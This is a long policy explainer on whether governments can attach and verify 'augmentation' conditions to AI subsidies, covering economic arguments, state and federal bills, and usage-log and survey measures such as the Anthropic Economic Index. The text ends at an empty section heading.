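# Can governments verify that firms use AI to augment workers rather than replace them?

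## What an augmentation condition is and why governments are considering one

An augmentation condition is a term in a grant, tax credit or contract that makes payment depend on a firm using AI to help its workers, or at least not using it to replace them. In a hypothetical case, an insurer with 200 claims handlers buys $2 million of AI software. The state gives it a $400,000 tax credit, a fifth of the price, provided it does not use the software to cut staff over the next three years. After one year the insurer has 180 handlers. Twelve retired and the firm hired nobody in their place, and eight moved to a new fraud investigation team. Managers attribute the decline to a mild winter that brought fewer claims, not to the software.

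Whether the insurer keeps its $400,000 depends on how a few terms are defined. Augmentation means using AI so that workers do their tasks better or take on new ones, while people still do the work. Automation means having AI do a task that a worker did before, which may or may not eliminate a job. For example, the software could read every incoming claim form while all 200 handlers stay busy with disputes. Replacement is the loss of a job, or a decision not to fill one, because AI does the work. The twelve unfilled jobs may therefore count as replacement although the insurer dismissed nobody, and the eight fraud investigators may be its best evidence of augmentation. Establishing that AI was the cause is hard because it requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what the firm would have done without the software, which a payroll file doesn't show.

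The tax credit is a conditional subsidy, public money that a firm gets or keeps only if it meets certain terms. Such subsidies often come with a clawback, which lets the government take back the money if the firm breaks a condition. If the insurer would have kept all its handlers anyway, the credit is a windfall that saves no jobs.

A government that wants to run a scheme like this has to do seven things:

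1. Define augmentation and replacement, and say which workers the terms cover and for how long.
2. Measure something that bears on the definition, such as headcount, hours, pay or the way staff use the software.
3. Compare the result with a baseline, the level of employment or pay against which it judges the firm's later record. For the insurer that could be the 200 handlers it had on the day of purchase, or the staffing of other insurers over the same mild winter.
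4. Make the firm report, usually through a declaration, a formal statement of what it did and why.
5. Audit enough of the reports that a false one carries some risk.
6. Pay, either in advance or once the results are in.
7. Recover the money from firms that broke the terms.

The scheme can be weaker than its weakest step, because failures compound. If auditors catch half of all breaches and the state gets its money back in half of those cases, a firm that takes the $400,000 and breaks its promise would return $100,000 on average. Better auditing would not help much if the definition let a firm count every employee with a chatbot login as augmented.

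### The argument over steering AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that both the firms that buy AI and the companies that build it have reasons to favor automation even where it is not the more productive choice. That could explain why firms might not buy tools that help workers without a subsidy, even when those tools also raise output. They call a technology pro-worker when it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. This is a stricter test than augmentation as defined above, and only one of their five types of technology passes it without qualification.

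For the buyers, the main reason is how a firm divides its profits. Workers whose knowledge a firm cannot easily do without often earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Suppose a product yields $100 million a year, with $40 million going to workers as rent and $60 million to shareholders. A new system reduces the total to $95 million but makes the workers easier to replace, so their rent falls to $20 million. The firm adopts the system because shareholders now get $75 million. The three economists cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who find that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents. Managers in conflict with a union have a further motive, since automation strengthens their bargaining position.

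Developers build what these buyers want. Path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to shape later ones, also favors automation. The leading AI companies have built their skills and sales around automation software, and start-ups build on the same platforms and sell to the same large firms. A tool that creates new work may need years of investment, while an automation product is ready to ship. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to ideology. They argue that the AI field treats artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as its highest goal, and that research money goes toward it.

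The logic of the rent argument is sound, but its practical importance is unclear. The economists call their view that firms neglect pro-worker tools an "informal assessment" and say that no authoritative estimates exist. They acknowledge that such tools may simply be less profitable, or that the market may eventually provide them. They also rely on the claim that AI is too unreliable to work alone and so makes a better collaborator than substitute, but this claim becomes harder to defend as AI improves.

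Within weeks, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied with a post, *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). The post mainly argues that nobody can foresee what a technology will do to jobs. Cash machines, which seemed likely to replace bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation helped launch ride-hailing. The post also argues that officials lack the knowledge scattered among firms that might let them pick winners, and that a plan based on today's jobs could block jobs nobody has thought of yet.

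The post also draws on the economist Joshua Gans, who finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker technology. Expertise earns a high wage partly because it is scarce. Universal schooling made millions of people more capable but also reduced the premium that the literate few had enjoyed, so even schooling would have mixed effects under the definition. AEI also asks what market failure a government would be correcting. Pollution was a clear case because companies did not pay for the damage, but the post argues that it is much less obvious what is mispriced with AI. The rent argument is an answer to this question, but the post does not address it.

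The forecasting objection is a stronger argument against a plan for choosing technologies than against a condition on a firm's conduct. A tax office can count the insurer's handlers after three years without predicting how AI will develop. But it needs a rule about where and when to count, and the cash machine example shows the risk of choosing badly. A subsidy that made banks keep the same number of tellers in every branch could have blocked the saving that paid for new branches. A rule that counted tellers across a whole bank after ten years might have allowed the change, but ten years is a long time to leave a tax credit open.

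*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job loss does not excuse failing to help workers now. This is a good argument for help that is worth having whatever AI does, such as better unemployment insurance, but a much weaker one for a subsidy whose value depends on telling good uses of AI from bad.

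Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy, but not an augmentation condition. The nine include public purchasing in health care and education, research grants, antitrust enforcement and a tax code that treats labor and software more evenly. None pays a firm on condition that it keeps or augments its own staff. They say it is "challenging to target human-complementary work in the abstract" and prefer to work through sectors where government already provides much of the funding.

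A subsidy for keeping workers can also have a simpler rationale, which is to give people time to adjust. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton, wants policy to push AI toward augmenting jobs, but he also wants to slow sudden waves of job loss. He points to David Autor's finding that the speed of the surge in Chinese imports did much of the harm to American factory towns. If a government only wants to slow job loss, it just has to check that people still have their jobs, but if it wants to change how firms use AI, it has to find out what those people now do.

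### Enacted law and official study

California has gone furthest in legislating on AI and employment, and its new laws regulate employers without paying them. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills, one of which bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Another requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, as the law firm Littler explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The worker protections listed in the Governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) include no subsidy for firms that retain workers or use AI to augment them.

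The subsidy idea entered the news in California four months earlier. On 21 May Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), and the same day a technology news site reported, in SiliconANGLE's *California to explore possible subsidies for companies that don’t replace workers* (2026), that the order has agencies look at possible subsidies for companies that retain workers instead of replacing them with machines. The order contains no such instruction. Four of its provisions come near it:

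- The state labor agency must review safety-net policies for displaced workers, including temporary programs that subsidize employment. That help goes to people who have already lost their jobs.
- The same agency must plan how to raise enrollment in Work Share, which pays partial unemployment benefits when an employer cuts hours instead of laying people off. The order calls the program underused.
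- By 15 October the Government Operations Agency had to give the governor options to "alter incentive structures" so that AI serves the public good. The examples are partnerships with industry, programs that direct some AI revenue to beneficial uses, and access to computing power.
- The state's business office must promote AI adoption, especially among small businesses, while supporting training and retention.

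The last of these may explain the press report. The order's phrase is "educational and other initiatives", but the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), uses "educational and incentive opportunities" in the same sentence as workforce retention. That wording is close to describing a retention subsidy, but the order does not include one. The closest program California already has is Work Share, which pays because hours fell, whatever the cause, so the state does not have to make any finding about AI.

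*California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI* (Meberg, 2026) reported in June that the state and the California Policy Lab, a University of California research group, had launched an early product of the order, a dashboard that tracks job losses related to AI. The order calls for figures by sector, drawn from unemployment insurance data. These could supply a baseline for an industry but could not show what a single firm did. Other reports, including the safety-net review and the Work Share plan, were due within 180 days, by 17 November. No published copy had surfaced by early December. The order requires agencies to give these reports to the governor but does not address publication.

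New York is also at the study stage. Governor Kathy Hochul met in October with a commission that is preparing recommendations on protecting workers from AI's effects (Browne 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). Proposals in other states range from penalties to rewards. The lawmakers drafting them struggle to pinpoint and quantify the job losses they want to prevent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*.

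### What the live proposals would pay for

The remaining conditions are only proposals, and they would reward different things. The easiest to administer is a tax credit proposed by two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the credit would cover 30% of a company's spending on AI training in subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Training is a proxy condition here, something easy to check that stands in for augmentation. An auditor can verify invoices and attendance, but the credit rewards the training itself, and a worker can finish a course and still lose the job.

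Anthropic (2026) included a retention credit in its Economic Policy Framework in June. The credit would run for several years and go to companies that, when they adopt AI, retain workers and redeploy them into "substantially different roles". Read strictly, that wording would cover the insurer's eight fraud investigators but exclude the 180 handlers who stayed in the same jobs with better software, although the handlers are the clearer case of augmentation. The idea appears as one entry in a table, with warnings that such credits can preserve jobs in a shock but can also prop up unproductive firms, and that a design would have to overcome noncompliance and fraud. Anthropic suggests the credit for an economy with unemployment near 5%. If unemployment reached recession levels of about 10% and exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, the company would support firm-level rules and incentives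 to manage the pace of displacement. It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it develops and sells an AI model, Claude.

Sperling's version is a "redeployment tax credit", which he proposed in a Financial Times commentary. It would lower a company's taxes if the company pays for apprenticeships and training instead of laying workers off, according to a summary by AI Directory. A second summary, Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers*, adds on-the-job training to what the credit would encourage and lists possible sources of funding, including a surtax on corporations and an end to the immediate tax write-off for investment in automation. Because the credit would reward training that replaces layoffs, a tax office would have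 to know that a layoff was coming and that the training prevented it.

Sperling has himself described the problems this kind of question caused in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by imports. It gave income support only to people who could prove that they had lost their jobs because of trade. The inquiries often delayed help when workers most needed it, and people who lost the same kind of job to automation or a bankruptcy got far less. He concludes that aid to workers should not depend on why a job disappeared. He also acknowledges the fear that subsidies for on-the-job training pay for what companies would have spent anyway, which is the windfall problem. A retention credit for firms raises the question of cause again, and the firms that hold the evidence also stand to gain from the answer.

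The most detailed text is the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July and that is awaiting committee action. The money would come from limiting bonus depreciation, a tax break, for AI data centers (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Part of the fund would go through states and local workforce boards to employers, for paid training, internal redeployment, wage support and help with finding new work. To get a grant, an employer would sign a compact with the Secretary of Labor. The compact would set targets for "retention, redeployment, or responsible transitioning" and pay standards for redeployed workers. It would also cover consultation with staff, reports on what happened to them, and procedures for recovering the money.

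Most of the seven steps are there, at least in outline, but the drafting leaves gaps. The bill's definitions do not cover "responsible transitioning", and because the three kinds of target are joined by "or", an employer could meet its compact by easing people out with some help. The recovery clause applies when an employer fails to meet the bill's requirements for the plan and the compact. Those requirements include setting targets in the compact, but they do not clearly make missing one a breach. The bill follows Sperling's advice for workers, who would not have to show that AI was the main cause of their trouble. For employers, it relies on expected effects. The grants serve "covered workers", whose jobs the employer expects AI, or a related redesign of tasks, to affect materially.

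## Defining augmentation so that a rule can use it

Warner's bill lets each employer and the Labor Department define good conduct in a compact. A tax credit open to thousands of firms can't be negotiated firm by firm, so it needs a definition that a tax inspector and a company lawyer would read the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues have tried to sort technologies in detail by how they affect workers. They didn't write their classification for a tax code, but it helps show where a legal definition would run into trouble.

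### Five types of technology

The three economists start from the premise that a skill earns money only if somebody needs it and it is scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology can therefore change a skill's value by changing how much employers need it or how many people can supply it.

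Their main illustration concerns aircraft mechanics, of whom the United States had 161,000 in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy:

- The Automator guides an uncertified person through inspections and repairs, using cameras and sensors mounted on a hard hat. The person needs only basic tools and a willingness to follow directions.
- The Assistant works with a trained mechanic. It analyzes photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests and procedures, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases.
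- Liftoff helps aircraft mechanics retrain to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that is short of experts.

The table lists the five types of technology in their paper, with the ratings they give. They class the Automator as automation and Liftoff as new task-creating. The first two examples extend their scenario.

| Type | What it does | Example from the hangar | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
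| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | The Assistant suggests a test, and a mechanic finds a familiar fault sooner | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes existing machines or software better, cheaper or faster | A new version of the Assistant answers twice as fast for the same price | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Gives machines tasks that workers used to do | The Automator does the diagnosis and the person turns the screws | No |
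| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require experts | A junior mechanic with the Assistant does a repair once reserved for a senior one | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Creates work that requires new expertise | Mechanics who trained with Liftoff service spacecraft | Yes |

Only the last type is "unambiguously pro-worker" in their terms. This is a problem for an augmentation condition, because most people would say that a tool augments a mechanic if it helps him or her do the same job better, and such a tool is of the labor-augmenting type. Expertise-leveling tools are ambiguous because they help some workers and hurt others. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen without a blood draw, a laboratory or a doctor's interpretation. That makes the technician more useful but may make the people who used to do those steps less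 useful.

Real products also span more than one type. The Assistant could fit four of the five rows because it speeds up familiar repairs, takes over paperwork, lets juniors do senior work and helps everyone tackle rare faults that they could not have handled before. The Automator poses a different problem, because a rule that only required people to remain in the work would allow it. It needs a person to do the manual work, at least until robots are dexterous enough, and an airline might even hire more people to use it. But Acemoglu and colleagues still expect mechanics' pay to fall, because the airline would no longer be paying for scarce knowledge.

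### One tool, three employment results

Labor-augmenting tools are rated "ambiguous" because of their effect on prices. When workers produce more, the price of their output tends to fall, and whether the firm then needs more or fewer workers depends on how much more its customers buy.

Suppose a repair company employs 100 mechanics and buys the Assistant, which raises output per mechanic by 25%. Competition makes the company pass on the whole gain, so its price falls in proportion, to 1/1.25 or 80% of the old one. The response of customers depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, the amount of work customers order grows by a factor of 1.25^*e*. Each mechanic now does 1.25 times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

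1.25^*e* ÷ 1.25 = 1.25^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity *e* | Change in work ordered | Mechanics the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | 89 |
| 1 | +25% | 100 |
| 2 | +56% | 125 |

The tool and the way the mechanics use it are the same in all three cases, so an inspector could examine the software and watch a full shift without learning whether the company was about to lose 11 jobs or gain 25. Nothing in this calculation pushes pay up either. Each mechanic produces 1.25 times as much at 0.8 times the price, which brings in the same revenue as before, so customers get the whole benefit.

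The calculation treats labor as the only cost, so it overstates how much the tool helps employment. If wages make up half the cost of a repair and the price of parts stays the same, the company can cut its price by only 10%. Keeping employment steady then requires an elasticity of demand of about 2.1, instead of 1. If the company faces little competition and leaves its price alone, customers order no more than before and 80 mechanics can do the work.

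Elasticity also differs between a firm and its industry. A company that cuts its price attracts new work and also takes work from rivals, so it usually faces a higher elasticity than its industry does. A subsidized repair company could therefore hire 25 mechanics while its competitors together let more than 25 go. A government that checked only the company's own headcount would count that as a success.

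### Can a tool spread a skill and also raise its value?

Gans raised the scarcity objection that AEI took up. A pro-worker technology has to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but a capability normally becomes cheaper when more people have it.

Gans says a normal person would count labor-augmenting, expertise-leveling and new task-creating tools as good for workers. He is annoyed that expertise-leveling tools fail the test, since leveling expertise is his job as a teacher. He accepts the economics behind the rating. Experts who face little competition resemble a monopoly, so workers as a group could earn less once more of them can do expert work, just as an industry can earn less in total once competitors enter. But he objects that nobody normally treats this as a reason to deny that wider access to skills is pro-worker.

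His word "paradox" is too strong. The price of a skill can rise even as more people acquire it, provided demand grows faster than supply. Growth in demand distinguishes the new task-creating type from the others. Liftoff trains more people to maintain spacecraft, but launch companies need these workers and almost nobody does the job yet, so no existing worker loses. Acemoglu and colleagues put leveling in a separate category because it can hurt existing workers. They also say a technology that fails their test may still be good for society, and the same could be true of universal schooling.

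That makes the definition logically sound, but it is still hard to apply. Liftoff passes because the economists assume that there are almost no incumbents. They note that its trainees will be the incumbents in a few years, and that a Liftoff II might then expose them to competition from newcomers. This doesn't worry them much, since most people dislike competition in practice. It would matter a good deal for a subsidy, because the same kind of product could qualify one year but not a few years later, after its market had filled up.

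To qualify as pro-worker, a technology has to create new tasks, and those tasks have to require scarce expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery. Some of these occupations were arguably new, but they required abilities that were common or quick to learn, and the pay was low. Where new tasks do require scarce expertise, whether it stays scarce depends on how many people later learn it.

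The paper's real examples show how much judgment this takes. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has a tool that helps engineers and electricians diagnose faults, and its users' average time for a maintenance report has reportedly halved. That gain alone would make the tool labor-augmenting or automating. The economists call it likely pro-worker because it makes expertise more effective and lets workers take on harder assignments, which they interpret as new tasks. They have no data on its effect on wages, and they concede that it could increase the supply of people able to do the work. A firm applying for a tax credit would have an incentive to interpret its own tool the same way. Gans raises a similar doubt about the economists' proposed teaching aid, which might let teachers do more sophisticated work or let more people teach.

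Gans had also challenged the distinction between automation and augmentation in earlier work with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb. Their Brookings paper, *The Turing Transformation*, argues that automating one person's work can augment another's. Most London taxi drivers studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and, together with ride-hailing apps, let almost anyone with a car offer the same service. In a call center for software support, AI that suggested replies helped the newest and least productive agents substantially and the best ones very little, if at all. The paper concludes that policymakers should look at which workers gain and lose, rather than whether a tool takes over a human task.

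Acemoglu and colleagues describe ride-hailing in much the same way but do not call it pro-worker. They stress that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 and 55% in 2018, although they grant that the apps opened the occupation to millions. The two groups of economists mostly agree about what happened but differ over whose gains should count. A statute would have to settle that, either by protecting the people on the payroll when the tool arrives or by counting the gains of whoever does the work afterwards.

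### What a condition could refer to

A drafter who gives up on classifying technologies must still base the condition on something an official can examine. The options are the tool, the tasks, the job, the number of workers, the wage bill and the value of workers' skills.

A list of approved tools would be simple to run because invoices show what a firm bought, but they don't show how the firm uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that prompts custodial workers and uses computer vision to check that they have finished a task, with the Flex app, through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little in technology, but they see only the first as potentially pro-worker, because it is meant to build up workers' autonomy while Flex is apparently meant to control them. They cannot say whether employers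 will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. A tool can be hard to classify even when it has a single owner. Patent examiners in the US government have an AI search tool that might free them to make deeper comparisons with earlier inventions, which would make their expertise more valuable, or might only speed up the same work.

A condition on tasks comes closer to what augmentation means, since it concerns who does what, but automating a task can either help or hurt the worker who used to do it. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023. Both technologies automate part of a writer's work, but only AI threatens the storytelling that writers are paid for. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains the difference more generally. Automating an occupation's simpler tasks raises pay because the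 remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify, while automating its most expert tasks lowers pay because more people qualify. The same task can be simple in one occupation and expert in another. Proofreading, for example, is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. An official list of tasks that firms may automate would therefore be wrong for some occupations.

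If the condition instead protected jobs, meaning positions or titles, it would miss changes in the work. A mechanic with the Automator could keep the same title while doing work a newcomer could do. Conversely, a rule that protected the post of claims handler would count the eight new fraud investigators at the insurer in the earlier example as losses.

Headcount and pay are easier to observe, but they can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that both looked bound to become obsolete 40 years ago. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left accounting clerks with harder reconciliations. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing and left inventory clerks with mainly counting and stocking. The last row of the table multiplies jobs by wages to estimate the change in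 each occupation's total pay.

| Change over about four decades | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −32% | +175% |
| Wages | +39% | −13% |
| Estimated wage bill | −5% | +139% |

A headcount rule would penalize what happened to accounting clerks and reward what happened to inventory clerks, while a wage rule would do the reverse. A government therefore has to decide whether it cares more about the number of jobs or their quality. The employment and wage figures cannot show what one firm's software purchase would do, because they describe whole occupations and reflect other forces besides software, such as Amazon's growth, which created many warehouse jobs.

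The wage bill, a firm's total spending on pay, reflects both headcount and pay levels. A rule based on it would catch a firm that kept all its staff but cut their pay, which a headcount rule would not. But it would miss a shift of money from some workers to others. A company that pays 100 mechanics $80,000 each spends $8 million a year. If it dismisses 20 of them and raises the pay of the other 80 to $100,000, it still spends $8 million. A few large raises for managers could also offset the savings from the dismissals.

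Acemoglu and colleagues care about the value of skills, which researchers can estimate for occupations. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* scored the tasks in 303 occupations by how specialized the vocabulary in their descriptions was. Between 1980 and 2018, when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. But a tax office cannot learn much about a single employer from this method, because the market sets the price of a skill. One airline that bought the Automator would barely change what other airlines pay mechanics, but if every airline bought it, mechanics' expertise might lose much of its value without any one airline being responsible. A firm's own payroll is not a good substitute, because pay may include the rents described earlier. A pay cut could mean that the firm has captured those rents while the skill is worth as much as ever to other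 employers.

The measures that come closest to the economists' idea are thus the hardest to tie to a particular firm. A drafter would probably do better to leave "augmentation" out of the operative clause and specify a result, for example that anyone employed on the day the firm buys the AI must not lose hours or pay for three years. Such a rule would not protect future applicants or prove that AI had helped anyone, but firms would at least know whom they had to protect and for how long.

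### The New York film credit bills

New York legislators tried to attach a condition on AI to an existing subsidy, the *Empire state film production credit*. It gives production companies a tax credit worth 30% of their qualified costs, with additions in some cases. Those costs cover work done in the state and generally include pay for performers, writers, directors, composers and crew, within limits.

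The New York State Senate's record of *Assembly Bill A7634B* (2023) contains three versions of the proposal. The first, from May 2023, would have barred companies that applied for the credit from using "synthetic media" in any part of a production where it would displace "any natural person". It defined synthetic media as text, images, video or sound that AI had fully or partly created or modified. The rule thus combined a test of what the tool produced with a test of its effect on people. The definition was broad enough to cover a soundtrack that an engineer had cleaned up with AI, so compliance would have depended almost entirely on the meaning of "displace", which the bill did not define.

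In October 2023 the sponsor replaced this text. The new version dropped synthetic media and its definition, and targeted productions that use AI "in a manner which results in the displacement of employees". It protected only employees "whose salaries are qualified expenses", while the first version had covered any natural person. It also replaced the prohibition on applicants with a definition of a qualified film that excluded offending productions.

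The counterpart in the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the tax law* (2023), makes an exception where a current collective bargaining agreement covering the employees permits "such replacement". In May 2024 the Assembly sponsors added autonomous vehicles to the test, presumably with drivers in mind. Sponsors in both chambers tried again in the next session with *Assembly Bill A6180* (2025) and *New York Senate Bill S06751* (2025), which kept the displacement test, the reference to autonomous vehicles and the exception for collective agreements.

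None of these bills became law. The legislative tracker BillTrack50, in its entries *NY S06751* (2025) and *NY A06180* (2025), shows a referral to committee on 7 January 2026 as the last action on both bills and lists them as dead from 5 June. The film credit's text contains no exclusion for AI.

If a bill had passed, the tax authorities would have had to decide what displacement means in a business that assembles a new crew for each film. Suppose a producer uses AI to fill a stadium with spectators instead of hiring 300 extras. No employee has lost a job, and the extras never had salaries on this production, so on a literal reading there were no "employees whose salaries are qualified expenses" to displace. On a broader reading the extras count, but then an auditor has to work out whom the producer would have hired without AI. Because of the words "results in", the auditor would have to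 establish that AI caused the displacement, which is also the difficulty with California's SB 951 on layoff notices. A television series would be easier to judge, because the auditor could compare its crew with the previous season's.

The limit to qualified salaries leaves another gap because only work in New York counts toward the credit. A production could replace a visual effects team in California with AI and still qualify. The statute also defines "qualified production costs" rather than "qualified expenses", although a court would probably treat the two as the same.

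In *Proposed Amendments to NY Film Production Tax Credit Would Disallow Costs* (2023), the law firm Greenberg Traurig asked whether computer-generated images that replace costumed characters would count, and what would happen if AI supplemented the dialogue. It also asked how an auditor would know where a production had used AI and whether that had displaced anyone. The firm described the Senate bill as removing the cost of AI from the credit calculation, but under the bill's text, a production that fails the test is not a qualified film and loses the whole credit. A production with $20 million in qualified costs would lose at least $6 million, even if AI displaced a single assistant editor. Such a large penalty for a small breach would give producers a strong reason to keep poor records of how they used AI, and might make officials reluctant to find a breach.

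The exception for collective agreements would spare an auditor some of these questions, since a contract is easier to check than a producer's intentions. But the drafting is flawed. The test refers to "displacement" and the exception to "replacement", and the bill defines neither. If an editor moves to a lesser role because AI now does the first cut, AI may have displaced the editor without replacing an employee. It is unclear whether a contract that permits replacement would cover that move. The exception also treats productions unequally, because a film with a union crew could keep its credit after displacing workers if the agreement allowed it, while a non-union film that did the same would lose the whole credit.

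The film credit's existing rules include tests that an auditor can check from a payroll, without knowing why anyone left or what software the production used. One requires certain older series to keep at least 80% of the previous season's staff to count as being in continuous production after a change of title or principal cast. Another adds ten percentage points to the credit on the cost of recording a film's score in New York if the production pays at least five musicians.

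## Reading augmentation from records of how AI is used

Unlike the film credit's payroll tests, a condition on augmentation itself requires evidence of how people and software divide the work. The most direct evidence is the log of AI use. When a claims handler asks a chatbot to draft a letter, the vendor may keep the request, the draft and every correction. An official could in principle read a sample of these records and judge whether the handler worked with the software or handed it the job. Anthropic has labeled its customers' conversations in roughly this way since early 2025, though for research rather than enforcement.

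### How the Anthropic Economic Index labels a conversation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from both its chat product, Claude.ai, and its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. An automated system matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of what each occupation involves, and to one of five interaction types, which Anthropic combines into two groups.

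| Interaction type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reports back, for example by pasting in an error message | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through successive versions together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |
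| Validation | Asks Claude to check or improve the user's own work | Augmentation |

Some very similar behavior is classified differently, as either automation or augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation. A user who commented on each of six drafts would presumably be iterating, which counts as augmentation, although the final email might be the same.

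The labels also describe only the person using the AI. A manager who asks Claude to explain a contract clause is learning, so the conversation counts as augmentation even if the manager used to pay a lawyer for the explanation. The classifier also has no data on what happens after the chat ends. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper on the index, notes that users may rework an answer elsewhere, which would make the true share of augmentation higher than the measured share.

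In chat, the two groups have stayed fairly close to even:

| Data | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, February 2025 | 57% | 43% | Not covered |
| August 2025 | Slightly behind automation | About 50% | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Automation "decreased sharply" |

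Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025 and then fell back. The Decoder reported that the share of directive conversations, in which users give one instruction and take the result, dropped from 39% to 32% by November. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) lists figures for February 2026, but they cover all chat conversations, not only those about work. That month, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so work made up less than half. A subsidy office would want the split between automation and augmentation for work conversations alone.

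The fall in API automation is harder to interpret, and the main text of the March edition does not quantify it. Businesses may have started to involve people more. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also begun to supply a large share of API traffic. It splits a coding job into many small calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the index classifies workflows. If that is right, measured automation could fall even while programmers delegated more than before. The June edition, the most recent, gives no new overall split in its main text.

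Results also depend on what the researchers count. Anthropic reported at the time that 77% of business uses through the API in the August 2025 data were automation. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives a figure of 97% for the same data because it counts the tasks in which automation was the dominant pattern. A theory paper, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), labels each task as either automation or augmentation, depending on which share is larger. One task in its worked table is labeled augmentation with 48.23% augmentation and 47.87% automation. A shift of two conversations in a thousand would have reversed the label. So narrow a margin may be acceptable in a model of the whole economy, but a firm that lost a $400,000 tax credit because of it would almost certainly challenge the decision in court.

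### Asking workers and firms instead

Logs only cover what people already do with AI. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked workers and AI experts how much human involvement tasks should have. They used a five-level Human Agency Scale, on which AI does the whole task alone at H1, the human and AI are equal partners at H3, and the task cannot proceed without continuous human involvement at H5. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Ratings came from 1,500 workers, who judged tasks from their own occupations, and 52 AI experts, who judged what the technology could do. In about 45% of the occupations, equal partnership was the level workers most often wanted, and workers tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

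Five levels suit a rule better than two, because a drafter could require H3 or above for certain tasks. But the workers' ratings are preferences, and the experts' ratings go out of date. The ratings are from 2025, and Anthropic's June 2026 edition describes Claude models that work on their own for hours. A firm could truthfully say that a task no longer needed the partnership it had needed when the rule came into force.

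The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes out every two weeks to a nationally representative sample of businesses and asks whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said they used AI, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed puts the figure for the second quarter of 2026 at just over 21%. A longer set of questions on AI ran last winter, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to use it.

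In a supplement from the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau also asked about headcount, and most firms that used AI reported that it had not changed their number of workers. A subsidy office would want to know something similar, but these answers are managers' opinions about how many workers they would have had without AI. Survey answers about AI are unreliable even on simpler points. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Firms have little motive to lie to the Census Bureau, partly because federal law bars it from using their answers for anything but statistics, but they would have a motive if their answers decided who got a tax credit.

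### Do the labels predict what happens to jobs?

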